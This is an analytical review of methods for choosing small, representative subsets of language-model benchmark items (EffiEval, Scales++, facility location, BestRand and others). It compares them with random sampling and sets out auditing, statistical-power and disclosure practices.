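EffiEval looks inside a single model, called the indicator, which first answers every item in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. A neuron here is a unit that responds to patterns in the text so far and makes some next words more likely and others less likely. For each piece of text that the indicator writes, every neuron gets a score:

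contribution = how strongly the neuron fires × how much its output favours the text that the model wrote

In each layer, EffiEval keeps only the highest scores, and the number it keeps equals 0.1% of the number of neurons in that layer. An item can therefore activate at most 14 neurons per layer, or 448 out of about 459,000 in total. The method doesn't use the correct answer, because it counts the neurons that contributed to whatever the indicator generated.

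If N(t) is the set of neurons that item t activates, the goal is to find the subset S of k items that maximises

|union of N(t) over all items t in S|

which is the number of different neurons that the subset activates. Finding the best subset exactly would take far too long on a real benchmark, so EffiEval builds one greedily:

1. Start with an empty subset.
2. Add the item that activates the most neurons not yet covered.
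3. Repeat until the subset has k items.

The following example adapts one from Wang and colleagues, with invented neurons labelled a to h:

| Item | Topic | Neurons | New neurons, first pick | New neurons, second pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Network security | a, b, c, d | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | Network security | a, b, c | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | Law | f, g, h | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Network security | a, b, c, d, e | 5 | Already chosen |

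Item 4 goes in first. The other security questions then add nothing, so item 3 goes in second, although it activates fewer neurons than item 1.

The greedy method always covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the neurons that the best possible subset of the same size would cover. To see why, suppose the best k items cover M neurons. At any step, adding all of those items would close the gap between the current coverage and M, so the greedy method can always pick an item that closes at least 1/k of it. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k × M, which is less than M/e. This guarantee applies only to the number of neurons covered, not to how well the subset ranks models.

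### How well the subsets rank models

Wang and colleagues ranked 17 models on four benchmarks and compared the rankings with those from the full benchmarks. Besides random items, they tried grouping the questions into clusters by their text and taking one from each. The table gives Kendall's tau, multiplied by 100, for subsets of 100 items:

| Benchmark | EffiEval | Random | Text clusters | tinyBenchmarks items |
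|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.9 | 87.4 | 87.0 | 79.6 |
| ARC | 87.4 | 86.5 | 87.2 | 85.1 |
| HellaSwag | 92.5 | 91.0 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
| MMLU | 89.1 | 85.8 | 86.5 | 87.8 |

Seventeen models make 136 pairs. On GSM8K, EffiEval put about 3 of these pairs in the wrong order and random sampling about 9. On MMLU, EffiEval put about 7 in the wrong order and random sampling about 10.

Only EffiEval's GSM8K result is clearly better than a lucky random draw. The random results are averages of five draws, which varied a lot. If tau is roughly normally distributed across draws, about 3% of random draws would do at least as well as EffiEval on GSM8K, compared with about 25% on MMLU, 33% on HellaSwag and 40% on ARC.

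EffiEval scored higher than metabench's items at the same subset sizes on GSM8K (93.7 vs. 89.3) and HellaSwag (92.8 vs. 85.5), but lower on ARC (87.8 vs. 93.7) and MMLU (88.5 vs. 93.3). Wang and colleagues suggest that a small subset can't consistently cover the model's capabilities on these harder benchmarks. They also appear to have scored the tinyBenchmarks and metabench items with a plain average instead of each method's own predictor, so the comparison probably understates how well those two methods work in normal use.

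Wang and colleagues calculated tau for each of five random draws and averaged the results, which gives a fair estimate of how a single draw performs. They argue that their results may overrate random sampling because repeated draws effectively make the subset larger, but that would be true if they had pooled the answers from all five draws.

They also report that EffiEval separates models more reliably than random selection. They selected a subset 50 times, worked out the range of scores each model received, and counted the pairs of models whose ranges didn't overlap. On MMLU, this was 82.4% of pairs with EffiEval and 44.9% with random items. However, this measure shows only that the method is consistent, which doesn't make its rankings right. EffiEval picks many of the same items every time, so its ranges are bound to be narrow. Even a fixed list of 100 badly chosen items would separate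 every pair that didn't tie exactly.

### Is the choice independent of performance?

Wang and colleagues say that EffiEval is independent of model performance. To check this, they split the items by whether the indicator answered them correctly. They drew equal numbers of items from the two groups, counted the neurons that each sample activated, and repeated this ten times. They found no significant difference between the two groups' counts using a Mann-Whitney test, which compares two sets of values by rank.

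With only ten values in each group, the test would miss a true difference of one standard deviation nearly half the time. The check also compares ordinary items, while the greedy method picks the items that add the most new neurons. Those items could be unusually easy or hard even if right and wrong answers activate the same number of neurons on average.

The subset scores are a more direct check, because a choice unrelated to performance should reproduce full-benchmark scores about as well as a random one. On GSM8K, EffiEval did worse: with 446 items, its mean absolute error was 2.0 points, compared with 1.0 for random items.

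Changing the indicator makes the problem much clearer. The table gives tau, again multiplied by 100:

| Benchmark | Items | Random | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 446 | 94.6 | 96.3 | 94.7 | 95.2 |
| ARC | 332 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 94.5 | 94.9 |
| HellaSwag | 125 | 91.1 | 86.7 | 92.3 | 95.9 |
| MMLU | 2,082 | 96.8 | 98.5 | 88.8 | 91.2 |

The 2,082 MMLU items chosen with Qwen2.5-7B as the indicator ranked models less accurately than 100 items chosen with Llama. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the easy questions mentioned earlier, which barely distinguished between models. The scores were also off by 10.9 points, more than ten times the error from random items and far too large to be due to chance in a subset of this size.

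Llama failed on HellaSwag for a different reason. Its safety training made it refuse some questions. Refusals tend to be worded alike, so they probably activate similar neurons and make quite different questions look redundant. Wang and colleagues replaced Llama with Qwen2.5-7B for HellaSwag in their main results.

Each of the three indicators did better than random sampling on three benchmarks and worse on the fourth. An evaluator could spot refusals by reading the indicator's answers, but would need other models' results to discover a failure like Qwen's on MMLU. The three indicators were among the 17 models ranked, at least 14 of which belong to the Qwen or Llama families. The tests therefore don't show whether an indicator gives models in its own family an advantage, or how well the method works for other families.

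Choosing the subset's size can also require results from other models. One of EffiEval's rules keeps adding items until the subset activates 80% of the neurons that the full benchmark activates, which requires only the indicator. Another finds 200 consecutive sizes at which tau stays above 0.9 and shows no trend, then takes the middle one. This rule gave 669 items for MMLU instead of 2,082, but calculating tau requires every model's full-benchmark score, so nobody could use it on a new benchmark.

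### Does neuron coverage measure anything useful?

Software testers have argued about neuron coverage since *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced it for testing neural networks. Programmers often measure what share of a program's code their tests run, since a test can't reveal a bug in a line it never runs. This is less useful for a neural network, where almost any input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* therefore measured the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. The 10,000 handwritten digits in a standard test set activated 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, so the measure seemed able to expose gaps in a set of tests.

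Critics found neuron coverage too easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, and notes that unusual behaviour can still appear after coverage reaches 100%. These results probably differ from those in *DeepXplore* because the experiments used different networks and different thresholds for counting a neuron as active.

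EffiEval's strict threshold avoids this problem. It resembles top-k neuron coverage, which *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines as the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer at least once. Twenty-five MMLU items would fall far short of full coverage by this measure.

Even with a stricter threshold, a test that activates more neurons is not necessarily better. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports only a limited link between coverage and a network's resistance to inputs altered to cause mistakes. Test quality may instead depend on how neurons work together, and *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes later measures that count pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. This research is about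 finding faults in a single network, so it applies only loosely to ranking language models.

In EffiEval's experiments, metabench's 96 MMLU items activated 10.6% of the neurons that the full benchmark activates, slightly less than the 11.5% for 100 random items. Metabench's items still ranked models better than either the random items or a subset of the same size that EffiEval chose to maximise neuron coverage. Good rankings therefore don't require high neuron coverage. Wang and colleagues also found that coverage well below 80% was enough to rank models accurately on MMLU. They suggest that different neurons can control closely related capabilities. If so, counting neurons overstates how many capabilities a subset covers.

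A case study provides some evidence for the method. The GSM8K item closest to a question about two people's ages was another age problem that needed the same kind of equation, while the most distant one involved the area of a floor. But a method that compared only the wording would probably have grouped these items the same way.

### Rating what each item demands

Scales++ replaces neurons with human-readable descriptions. GPT-4o rates every item from 0 to 5 on 16 demands, including logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and knowledge of social science. Each demand has a written scale with examples. On the attention scale, asking whether Madrid is the capital of Spain is level 0, and finding ten blue suitcases in live video of a busy airport is level 4.

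Bean and colleagues turn these ratings into an estimate as follows:

1. Compress the 16 ratings to three numbers per item and group the items into k clusters.
2. Run the target model on the item nearest the centre of each cluster.
3. Average the results, weighting each by the size of its cluster.
4. For each demand, fit a curve that predicts the target's chance of success from an item's level. Average the 16 predictions for every item that the model did not answer.
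5. Combine the two estimates.

The weight on the cluster average in the last step is

b²/(b² + v)

where b is the estimated bias of the curve-based estimate and v is the variance of the cluster average. If the curves are off by about 2 points and the cluster average has a standard error of 4 points, the weight is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2. A cluster average of 70% and a curve-based estimate of 74% then give 73.2%. Because Scales++ fits the curves to the target's own answers, they don't pull a strong new model towards the scores of older ones.

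Bean and colleagues tested the method on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 95 models as targets. Scales++ Lite is a cheaper version in which a small neural network predicts GPT-4o's ratings. The random baseline drew from each benchmark in proportion to its size. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points:

| Share of leaderboard | Items | Random | Scales++ | Scales++ Lite |
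|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 72 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.5% | 143 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1% | 287 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| 2% | 573 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Scales++ clearly leads only in the smallest subset, and even there the gap is about two standard errors. Once the subset reaches 2% of the leaderboard, Scales++ ties with random sampling.

On single benchmarks, Scales++ usually did worse than random sampling. Bean and colleagues tested subsets of 1% and 2% on each of the six benchmarks. Random sampling had the lower error in seven of the 12 comparisons, Scales++ in three, and two were ties. The worst case was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. With a 2% subset, the error was 13.2 points for Scales++ and 9.8 for random sampling. The ratings Scales++ uses are probably better for telling a maths problem from a common-sense question than for telling two maths problems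 apart. On GSM8K, only 52.3% of items have a unique set of ratings.

Bean and colleagues suggest that the method works best on benchmarks where 60–85% of items have unique ratings. This is little more than a guess, since the share was at least 84% on every benchmark except GSM8K.

Whether rating items saves computation also depends on the method it is compared with. Rating the leaderboard takes 16 calls for each of 28,659 items, or about 459,000 calls. That is far fewer than the 8.6 million needed to run 300 source models, but random sampling needs none. Random sampling could match the error of 3.2 points with about 50 more items per model, so rating would break even only after roughly 9,000 models had been evaluated. If running the target on one item takes 100 times as much computation as a rating call, as it might for an agent or a model that reasons at length, rating breaks even after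 about 90 models. Scales++ Lite, which rated the whole leaderboard in under 20 minutes, would break even after far fewer models.

Humanity's Last Exam is a better test of what Scales++ is for, because no item-by-item results were public. Bean and colleagues ran six recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the full benchmark. With 2% of the items, or about 50, the error was 2.9 points for Scales++ and 3.2 for random sampling, a gap well within the noise. With 1%, the errors were 3.5 and 5.3, a clearer advantage for Scales++. GPT-4o's ratings can apparently be useful even for questions it can't answer, though six models are too few to say how reliably.

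The choice of items accounts for only part of this gain. With 2% of the items, the cluster average alone had an error of 3.4 points, slightly worse than random sampling, so the gain at that size came from the curves. The curves might have worked just as well with random items, but Bean and colleagues did not test this.

The subset they released may also depend more on model results than the method suggests. They describe it as the "best performing predictor items" at each size. If they picked the best of their ten runs by its error on the six models, then those models' results influenced the choice, and the subset will look more accurate on them than on new models.

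GPT-4o can also bias the ratings by overrating the demands of questions with unfamiliar wording, or by missing a difficulty that affects other models more than itself. The cluster weights reduce the effect of this bias by restoring each cluster's share of the benchmark, a correction that EffiEval's plain average lacks. But the weights can't correct for differences between items in the same cluster that the 16 ratings don't capture.

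### Comparing items by their text

Using only the items' text takes even less computation. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) combine each question with its reference answer or grading tests and use a language model to convert the result into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content.

Their method, facility location, takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses near customers. It chooses the subset A that maximises

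f(A) = sum over all items i of [highest similarity between i and any item in A]

A greedy search works here too, with the same 63% guarantee for f. Suppose a benchmark has 100 algebra questions, 50 law questions and one garbled question. Any two questions on the same topic have a similarity of 0.8, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. An algebra question adds the most to f, 1 + 99 × 0.8 = 80.2, so the search picks one first. A law question then adds 40.2, while the garbled question adds only 1. The search therefore prefers items that represent many others. A method that always picks the item farthest from those already chosen could just as easily pick the garbled question second, because it and the law questions are equally far from the algebra question.

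Yao and colleagues tested this on 35 benchmarks with 61,498 items and 18 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmarks cover tool use, coding, following instructions, knowledge and maths. The errors below are percentages of the true score, so an error of 5% on a score of 60 is 3 points. The capability columns average the errors in the five capability scores.

| Method | Overall, 80 items | Capability, 80 items | Overall, 200 items | Capability, 200 items |
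|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 5.0% | 14.1% | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| Random | 8.4% | 21.3% | 7.9% | 17.4% |
| Text clusters | 8.0% | 25.4% | 6.1% | 14.1% |
| Farthest item first | 13.9% | 29.0% | 10.6% | 15.0% |
| Hardest items | 69.3% | 69.2% | 67.8% | 68.4% |

Facility location did best of these methods at both subset sizes. The other eight text-based methods all had larger capability errors than random sampling at 80 items. Six of them used determinantal point processes, which favour items that differ from one another, so variety in the text is not enough by itself to beat random sampling.

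The random baseline has a serious handicap, though. The score that Yao and colleagues want to estimate gives all 35 benchmarks equal weight, but MMLU has 14,042 items and each of the three smallest benchmarks has 30. They don't say that they balanced the random draws, and judging by the errors, they probably didn't. A plain random draw of 80 items would include items from only about half of the benchmarks, and a draw of 200 would include items from about 25. This would explain why the baseline's error hardly falls as the subset grows.

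Facility location, by contrast, treated items from different benchmarks as having nothing in common, which stops one large benchmark from crowding out the rest. It still beat the random baseline without this rule, but the fairest comparison would be a random draw of two or three items from every benchmark. Facility location's overall error didn't fall as the subset grew from 80 to 200 items, which suggests a bias that more items won't remove.

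The method also relies partly on model scores. For each item, it keeps only the closest matches, and Yao and colleagues used the results of 12 models to decide how many to keep. An evaluator with a new benchmark would have to take that number from elsewhere.

Tests by other researchers are less favourable. Ling and colleagues tried facility location and three other text-based methods on six single benchmarks, keeping 20% of the items. The methods' average errors were often much larger than those of random sampling and varied widely between benchmarks. One of the three other methods, from *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, takes at most one item from any small region of the embedding space. This reduces the share of common question types in the subset, and a plain average does not correct for that.

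The two sets of results are compatible. Yao and colleagues spread a few items over many unequal benchmarks, where random sampling can easily leave some benchmarks out. Ling and colleagues took a large share of a single benchmark, where random sampling is already accurate and any bias in how items are chosen is easier to see. Ling and colleagues also used a different embedding model and were promoting a rival method.

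Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, provide a fairer comparison, because their random draws gave 40 tasks equal chances. They tested 18 models that handle audio on about 16,000 items. The table shows the Pearson correlation between subset and full-benchmark scores, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship:

| Items | Random | Text embeddings | Sound embeddings | Both, plus source-model scores |
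|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.559 | 0.466 | 0.736 | 0.651 |
| 20 | 0.718 | 0.627 | 0.445 | 0.831 |
| 50 | 0.856 | 0.877 | 0.870 | 0.934 |
| 100 | 0.916 | 0.921 | 0.904 | 0.963 |
| 200 | 0.959 | 0.936 | 0.943 | 0.977 |

Text embeddings did worse than random sampling with 10, 20 and 200 items, and only slightly better with 50 and 100. Sound embeddings were erratic, falling from 0.736 with 10 items to 0.445 with 20. The combination that included source-model scores did best with 20 or more items, so past results are worth using when they exist.

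For agents, a record of earlier runs may be more useful than a list of passes and failures. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) converts an agent's steps into embeddings and uses them to pick representative tasks. This method beat random sampling when the subset held 5% or 10% of the tasks. Choosing by past outcomes alone was not consistently better than random sampling, and did worse at 20% and above. The method needs earlier runs of the same tasks, so it suits repeated tests of an agent under development, not a new benchmark.

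### What to do with a new benchmark

Without past results, the cost of choosing items matters as much as their quality. For a 100-item subset of a benchmark the size of MMLU, the methods require the following work before the first target model runs:

| Method | Preparation |
|---|---|
| Random, with or without categories | None |
| Facility location | 14,042 text embeddings |
| EffiEval | 14,042 answers from a model whose neurons are accessible |
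| Scales++ | 224,672 ratings |
| Scales++ Lite | 14,042 passes through a small model |
| BestRand | 2,000 answers, from five models on 400 items |

BestRand, the method from Ling and colleagues, uses model scores, but only to reject random subsets that are unusually easy or hard for the five models. On 44 text benchmarks, it cut the average error from 7.4 to 6.3 points for subsets with 2% of the items, and from 2.1 to 1.7 for subsets with 20%. In the test on six benchmarks, it had the lowest error on five and nearly tied for the lowest on the other. For an evaluator willing to use some scores, BestRand takes less compute than EffiEval and is better tested.

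It also reduces the risk of publishing a subset that is poor by chance. *HoloCosm* (2026) drew ten random subsets at each of five sizes from three benchmarks and found that their quality varied substantially, even when it was good on average.

If the budget allows no preparation, random sampling within categories is the safest choice, with weights to restore each category's share. The evidence for Scales++ is strongest when the subset has fewer than about 100 items and the questions are very diverse. Facility location may also help in those conditions, but it has yet to beat a balanced random draw. When the subset has several hundred items from a single benchmark, neither method has shown a reliable advantage over random sampling.

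## How to test a subset against the three criteria

An evaluator can measure any subset's errors on models that have complete results and were not used to choose the items. It is harder to judge whether an error is unusually large, because any 100 items will give inaccurate estimates for some models.

Random subsets provide the comparison, and they should match the tested one in size, mix and weights, as in the study by Zheng and Yang. If c out of R random subsets do at least as badly as the tested one, the p-value is

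(c + 1)/(R + 1)

With 1,000 random subsets, the lowest possible p-value is therefore about 0.001.

### An audit of an imagined subset

Suppose a developer publishes a 100-item subset of a benchmark the size of MMLU, which has 14,042 items in 57 subjects. The developer used results from 300 source models and picked mostly items of medium difficulty. An auditor finds 60 other models with results on the full benchmark. Thirty of them resemble the source models, ten are newer but no stronger, ten are stronger than every source model, and ten come from developers that made none of the source models.

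The auditor weights the subset's items by subject and gets these results, which are invented. An error is the subset score minus the full-benchmark score, in percentage points:

| Check | Tested subset | Middle 95% of random subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects with at least one item | 44 | 36 to 46 |
| Average error, models like the sources | +0.5 | −6 to +6 |
| Average error, newer models | +1.5 | −6 to +6 |
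| Average error, stronger models | +8 | −4 to +4 |
| Average error, unrelated models | −2 | −6 to +6 |
| Largest gap between two families' average errors | 3.5 | 0 to 4 |

For the first row, the random subsets match the tested subset only in size, because matching its subjects as well would make the counts identical. For the other rows, they match it in both size and subjects.

**Representativeness.** The subset covers 44 subjects, slightly more than expected by chance. The 13 missing subjects contain 12% of the benchmark's items. If a model scores 10 points lower on those subjects than on the rest, leaving them out raises its overall score by 1.2 points, and no weighting of the other 44 can correct this.

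The auditor also compares weighted and raw scores. Suppose that, for the 30 models similar to the sources, the raw averages are 4 points too low and the weighted averages are 0.5 points too high. The subject mix then explains nearly all of the error in the raw averages.

Errors by subject are not very informative, because each covered subject has only about two items. If the share of models that solve an item has a standard deviation of 28 points across items, the models' average score on two random items has a standard error of 28/√2, or about 20 points. Merging the subjects into four broad areas of 25 items each reduces the standard error to 5.6 points. Even then, an area's average error must exceed about 11 points to look unusual.

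To test **fairness**, the auditor lists the models that the subset will be used to score and checks whether they, their base models or their close relatives are among the 300 source models. If any are, the auditor compares their errors with those of outside models with similar full-benchmark scores, as Li did for MMLU-Pro.

The other part is to compare errors between families. If the gap is 3.5 points and 95 of the 1,000 random subsets have a gap at least as large, the p-value is 96/1,001, or about 0.10. This is weak evidence that the choice of items favours a family, but the gap still affects any comparison of the families that uses this subset.

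**Generalisability.** The subset works well for models like the sources. Its average error of 0.5 points is closer to zero than that of about five in six random subsets. It also works for the newer models and the unrelated ones, but it overrates the stronger models by 8 points, which a random subset would almost never do. The developer's preference for items of medium difficulty would explain this. The developer should add hard items or warn users not to treat a strong model's subset score as an estimate of its full score. The subset may still rank the strong models correctly, so the auditor should check their order separately.

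If the six checks were independent, a random subset would fall outside at least one of the 95% ranges about a quarter of the time. An error of 8 points is too far outside its range for chance to be a likely explanation, but a borderline failure would deserve less attention. The number of models can also mislead, because ten models fine-tuned from the same base model provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

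The audit works only once on the same models. If the developer responds to a failed audit by trying new subsets until one passes, the 60 audit models have become source models, and the next audit needs new models.

Li applied a similar comparison to two subsets of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. SWE-bench Lite keeps 300 of the 2,294 tasks. Of 276 pairs of models, four changed order between Lite and the full benchmark, compared with one to nine for random subsets of the same size. SWE-bench Verified keeps 500 of 1,699 tasks that people had reviewed, and two pairs changed order, compared with zero to six for random subsets. By this measure, neither subset changes the ranking more than a random subset of the same size would.

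### What 100 items cannot settle

A subset can pass every check and still be too small to separate two models. Suppose one of the models is right and the other wrong on 20% of items. Only these items affect the gap between their scores. On n random items, the standard error of the gap is about

√(0.2/n)

which is 4.5 points for 100 items. A subset of that size contains about 20 items on which the models differ, and one model has to win at least 15 of them before a two-sided sign test gives a p-value below 0.05. That is a gap of 10 points.

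For the gap to equal 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for 95% confidence, the evaluator needs n = 0.2 × (1.96/gap)² items:

| True gap | Items to reach the threshold on average | Items for an 80% chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 | 160 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 |
| 2 points | 1,900 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 7,700 | 15,700 |

If a subset has only the number of items in the middle column, the observed gap will fall below the threshold about half the time by chance. The last column corrects for this, and its figure for a one-point gap is more items than MMLU has. An evaluator who cares only about the models' order on MMLU itself can apply the correction for a finite benchmark, which reduces 7,700 items to about 5,000. Weighted sampling and good predictors can reduce the numbers further, but even a threefold reduction from 7,700 would leave about 2,600.

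Full benchmarks can also fail to separate closely ranked models. Li cites a study of SWE-bench Verified in which paired tests could not separate any two neighbours among the top 30 entries. The researchers then rescored the entries on only the tasks that some but not all of the top 20 had solved. This spread the scores out and swapped three neighbouring pairs, but the tests still couldn't separate any of them. Dropping tasks on which two models have the same result makes the gap look bigger without adding evidence about which model is better.

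Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Lessons from shortened psychological tests

Psychologists have long faced the same problem when shortening questionnaires. In *On the sins of short-form development*, Smith, McCarthy and Anderson (2000) criticised researchers for assuming too readily that a short form inherits the validity of the full one. They identified two general and nine specific errors. They wanted developers to meet a high standard of evidence, not to stop making short forms.

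*Development of the Spence Children’s Anxiety Scale*, which concerns a shortened questionnaire, lists the nine procedures that Smith and colleagues recommend. Most have a close counterpart for evaluation subsets:

| For a short questionnaire | For an evaluation subset |
|---|---|
| Weigh the time saved against the validity lost | Compare it with a random subset that costs as much to choose and run |
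| Preserve as much of the content as possible | Count the items in each category |
| Give the short form to a new sample of people | Score models that played no part in the selection |
| Measure the overlap with the full form | Compare subset scores with full-benchmark scores |
| Check how well it classifies people | Check how often it puts two models in the right order |

Widaman, Little and colleagues (2011), in *On Creating and Using Short Forms of Scales in Secondary Research*, describe two risks of choosing items by their statistics. Keeping the items that correlate most strongly with one another makes a short form more reliable, but it can also narrow the content until the test measures the intended trait less well. The items that look best in one dataset may also do so partly by chance. An evaluator who keeps only the items with the highest IRT discrimination runs both risks.

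Including the subset's own items in the full score also inflates the correlation between the two. In *Psychometric evaluation of the problematic internet use questionnaire in Chinese emerging adults*, Fung, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested nine-item and six-item versions of an 18-item questionnaire. Scores on the short versions correlated at 0.92 and 0.83 with the full score, but at only 0.70 and 0.60 with the score on the items each version left out.

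Part of that fall is unavoidable, because the remaining items form a shorter and noisier test than the full 18. Given the full questionnaire's internal consistency of 0.87, we would expect a random nine-item half to correlate at about 0.94 with the full score and 0.77 with the other half. Both correlations were slightly lower for the published nine-item version, so its high correlation of 0.92 is not evidence that its items were well chosen.

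Fung and colleagues also note that they took the short-form scores from people's answers to the full questionnaire, although Smith and colleagues recommend giving the two forms separately. *Meta-Heuristics in Short Scale Construction* defends this shortcut on the grounds that fatigue and question order affect a long questionnaire more than a short one. The shortcut is even safer for language models when the evaluator asks each question in a fresh conversation. But if the subset and full scores come from the same run, they share lucky and unlucky answers.

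### Scoring on items the method never saw

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, avoid the overlap by reserving items for scoring and withholding the target model's answers to them from the prediction methods. The usual procedure compares the estimate with the full-benchmark score, so any method given every answer has an error of zero, even if it is useless for predicting results on new questions.

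In the earlier example of 100 items drawn from a benchmark of 200, the plain average had a standard error of 2.8 points as an estimate of the full score and 5.7 points as a prediction of the score on the other 100 items. The first figure is right for reproducing the benchmark's score, while the second is more relevant to predicting how the model will do on similar questions. For 100 items from MMLU, the two figures are almost identical because the subset is less than 1% of the benchmark.

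Krumdick and colleagues want to estimate θ, the model's true chance of answering a question of a given type correctly. (In the IRT formulas, θ stood for ability.) They show that with u reserved items,

expected squared error on reserved items = expected squared error against θ + θ(1 − θ)/u

The last term is the noise in the reserved items. It is the same for every method, so the comparison between methods is fair. If the scoring items include some that a method has already used, its error also depends on how many of them it used and how closely its estimate follows them. This can favour one method over another if they draw different numbers of items from each task.

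One study ran 65 models on 109,564 items from 163 tasks. Each of its 20 rounds used 55 models as sources and 10 as targets, and reserved 128 items per task. The study's own method uses an item response theory (IRT) model with one general ability and a few narrower ones, and picks each new item to make its predictions as precise as possible. After a target had answered 16 items, the method predicted its scores on 112 other tasks with a mean absolute error below 7 points. After 128 items, the error was below 6 points. The target had answered no items from those 112 tasks, but the source models had, so the method already had estimates of how hard those items were.

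Predicting reserved items from the same task is closer to ordinary benchmark compression. The errors, in percentage points, were:

| Method | 16 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|
| Average, pulled towards the source models' average | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Linear regression | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| IRT with one ability, most informative items | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| IRT with several abilities, chosen items | 5.5 | 3.4 |

Choosing items well helps most when there are few of them. With 128 items, much of the remaining error is probably noise in the reserved items. For a model with 80% accuracy, a prediction based on the exact value of θ would still be off by 2.8 points on average. A method that accounts for the difficulty of the reserved items can do somewhat better.

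Krumdick and colleagues also counted tokens, because the number of items is a poor guide to cost. For GPT-4o, an average item from one hard reasoning task costs 60 times as much as an MMLU question on world religions. When they divided each item's information by its expected token count, the tokens needed to reduce the error to 7 points fell from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing items by lowest cost alone worked much worse.

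These results come from a random split of the models, so they don't show how well the method would work on models stronger than all the source models. The main tests also exclude reasoning models. A preliminary test on one such model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no significant loss of accuracy when the model reasoned at length, but the test covered only 16 tasks.

### A formal test of representation

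Procaccia, Schiffer and colleagues (2025), in *Metritocracy*, define representation in terms of the models' rankings. They select whole metrics, where a metric is anything that ranks the models, such as the score on one of HELM's scenarios. Let N be the full set of metrics and K the chosen subset, and let C(N, r, a) be the number of metrics in N that rank model a among the top r. The subset satisfies positional representation for group size g if, for every model a and every cutoff r,

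C(K, r, a) ≥ C(N, r, a)/g, rounded down

Suppose there are 100 metrics and g is 10. A model that comes first on 23 metrics must come first on at least two of the chosen ones. If it is in the top two on 76 metrics, it must be in the top two on at least seven of the chosen ones. A model that comes first on only nine metrics is not guaranteed to come first on any of the chosen ones. A smaller g extends the guarantee to models that do well on fewer metrics, but it requires choosing more metrics.

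This prevents a subset from hiding a model's strengths, but not from exaggerating them. A model that comes first on ten of the 100 metrics could come first on every chosen one. Procaccia and colleagues therefore add positional proportionality, which requires each model to rank in the top r on nearly the same share of metrics in the subset as in the full set. If the allowed difference is 4 percentage points, a model that comes first on 20% of all metrics must come first on 16–24% of the chosen ones.

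Procaccia and colleagues tested the idea with 120 models on 141 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. A simple greedy algorithm found a subset that was smaller than the official 24-task version and also guaranteed representation for a smaller g. Like other methods based on past results, this one has no guarantee for new models, and they recommend recomputing the subset occasionally.

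The definition does not suit single questions, which only divide models into those that answer correctly and those that do not, but a more general version does. It takes any list of groups, such as subjects, languages or difficulty levels, and requires the subset to contain at least 1/g of each group's members, rounded down. On MMLU, guaranteeing an item from each of the smallest subjects requires g to be at most 100. Even at g = 100, the quotas add up to 121 items, so a 100-item subset cannot meet this standard, although it can include one item from every subject.

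### What a release should disclose

All these checks compare a subset with its benchmark or with similar items, so they can't detect a benchmark that represents its field badly, and a subset that passes them may reproduce a poor selection of questions. Bean and colleagues found that 27% of benchmarks relied partly on convenience sampling and another 12.3% relied on it alone.

Outsiders can run the audit only if the developer publishes enough information. For benchmarks filtered by model results, Li recommends that a release state:

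- which models were on the panel, and which family line each belongs to
- the rule for keeping an item, including how it treats ties
- the size of the panel
- whether any of the answers being scored also helped to choose the items

Li also asks developers to name the population of questions that a ranking is meant to describe, and to keep the panel's item-by-item results, the versions of their inputs and the analysis code. Anyone who publishes a comparison should report results for the panel models and models related to them separately from results for other models. They should also say whether the models' order changed or only their scores, and whether any change in order is too large to be sampling error.

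The release of an evaluation subset should also include the scoring formula and any weights, or users may report a raw average that the developer never intended. It should state how many candidate subsets the developer tried and which models' results the developer used to choose between them. If the developer drew the items at random, the release should give each item's chance of selection.

If an evaluator publishes the items, other developers can tune their models to those 100 questions. The evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing the sampling procedure and drawing a new subset for each round of comparisons, with every model in a round answering the same items.
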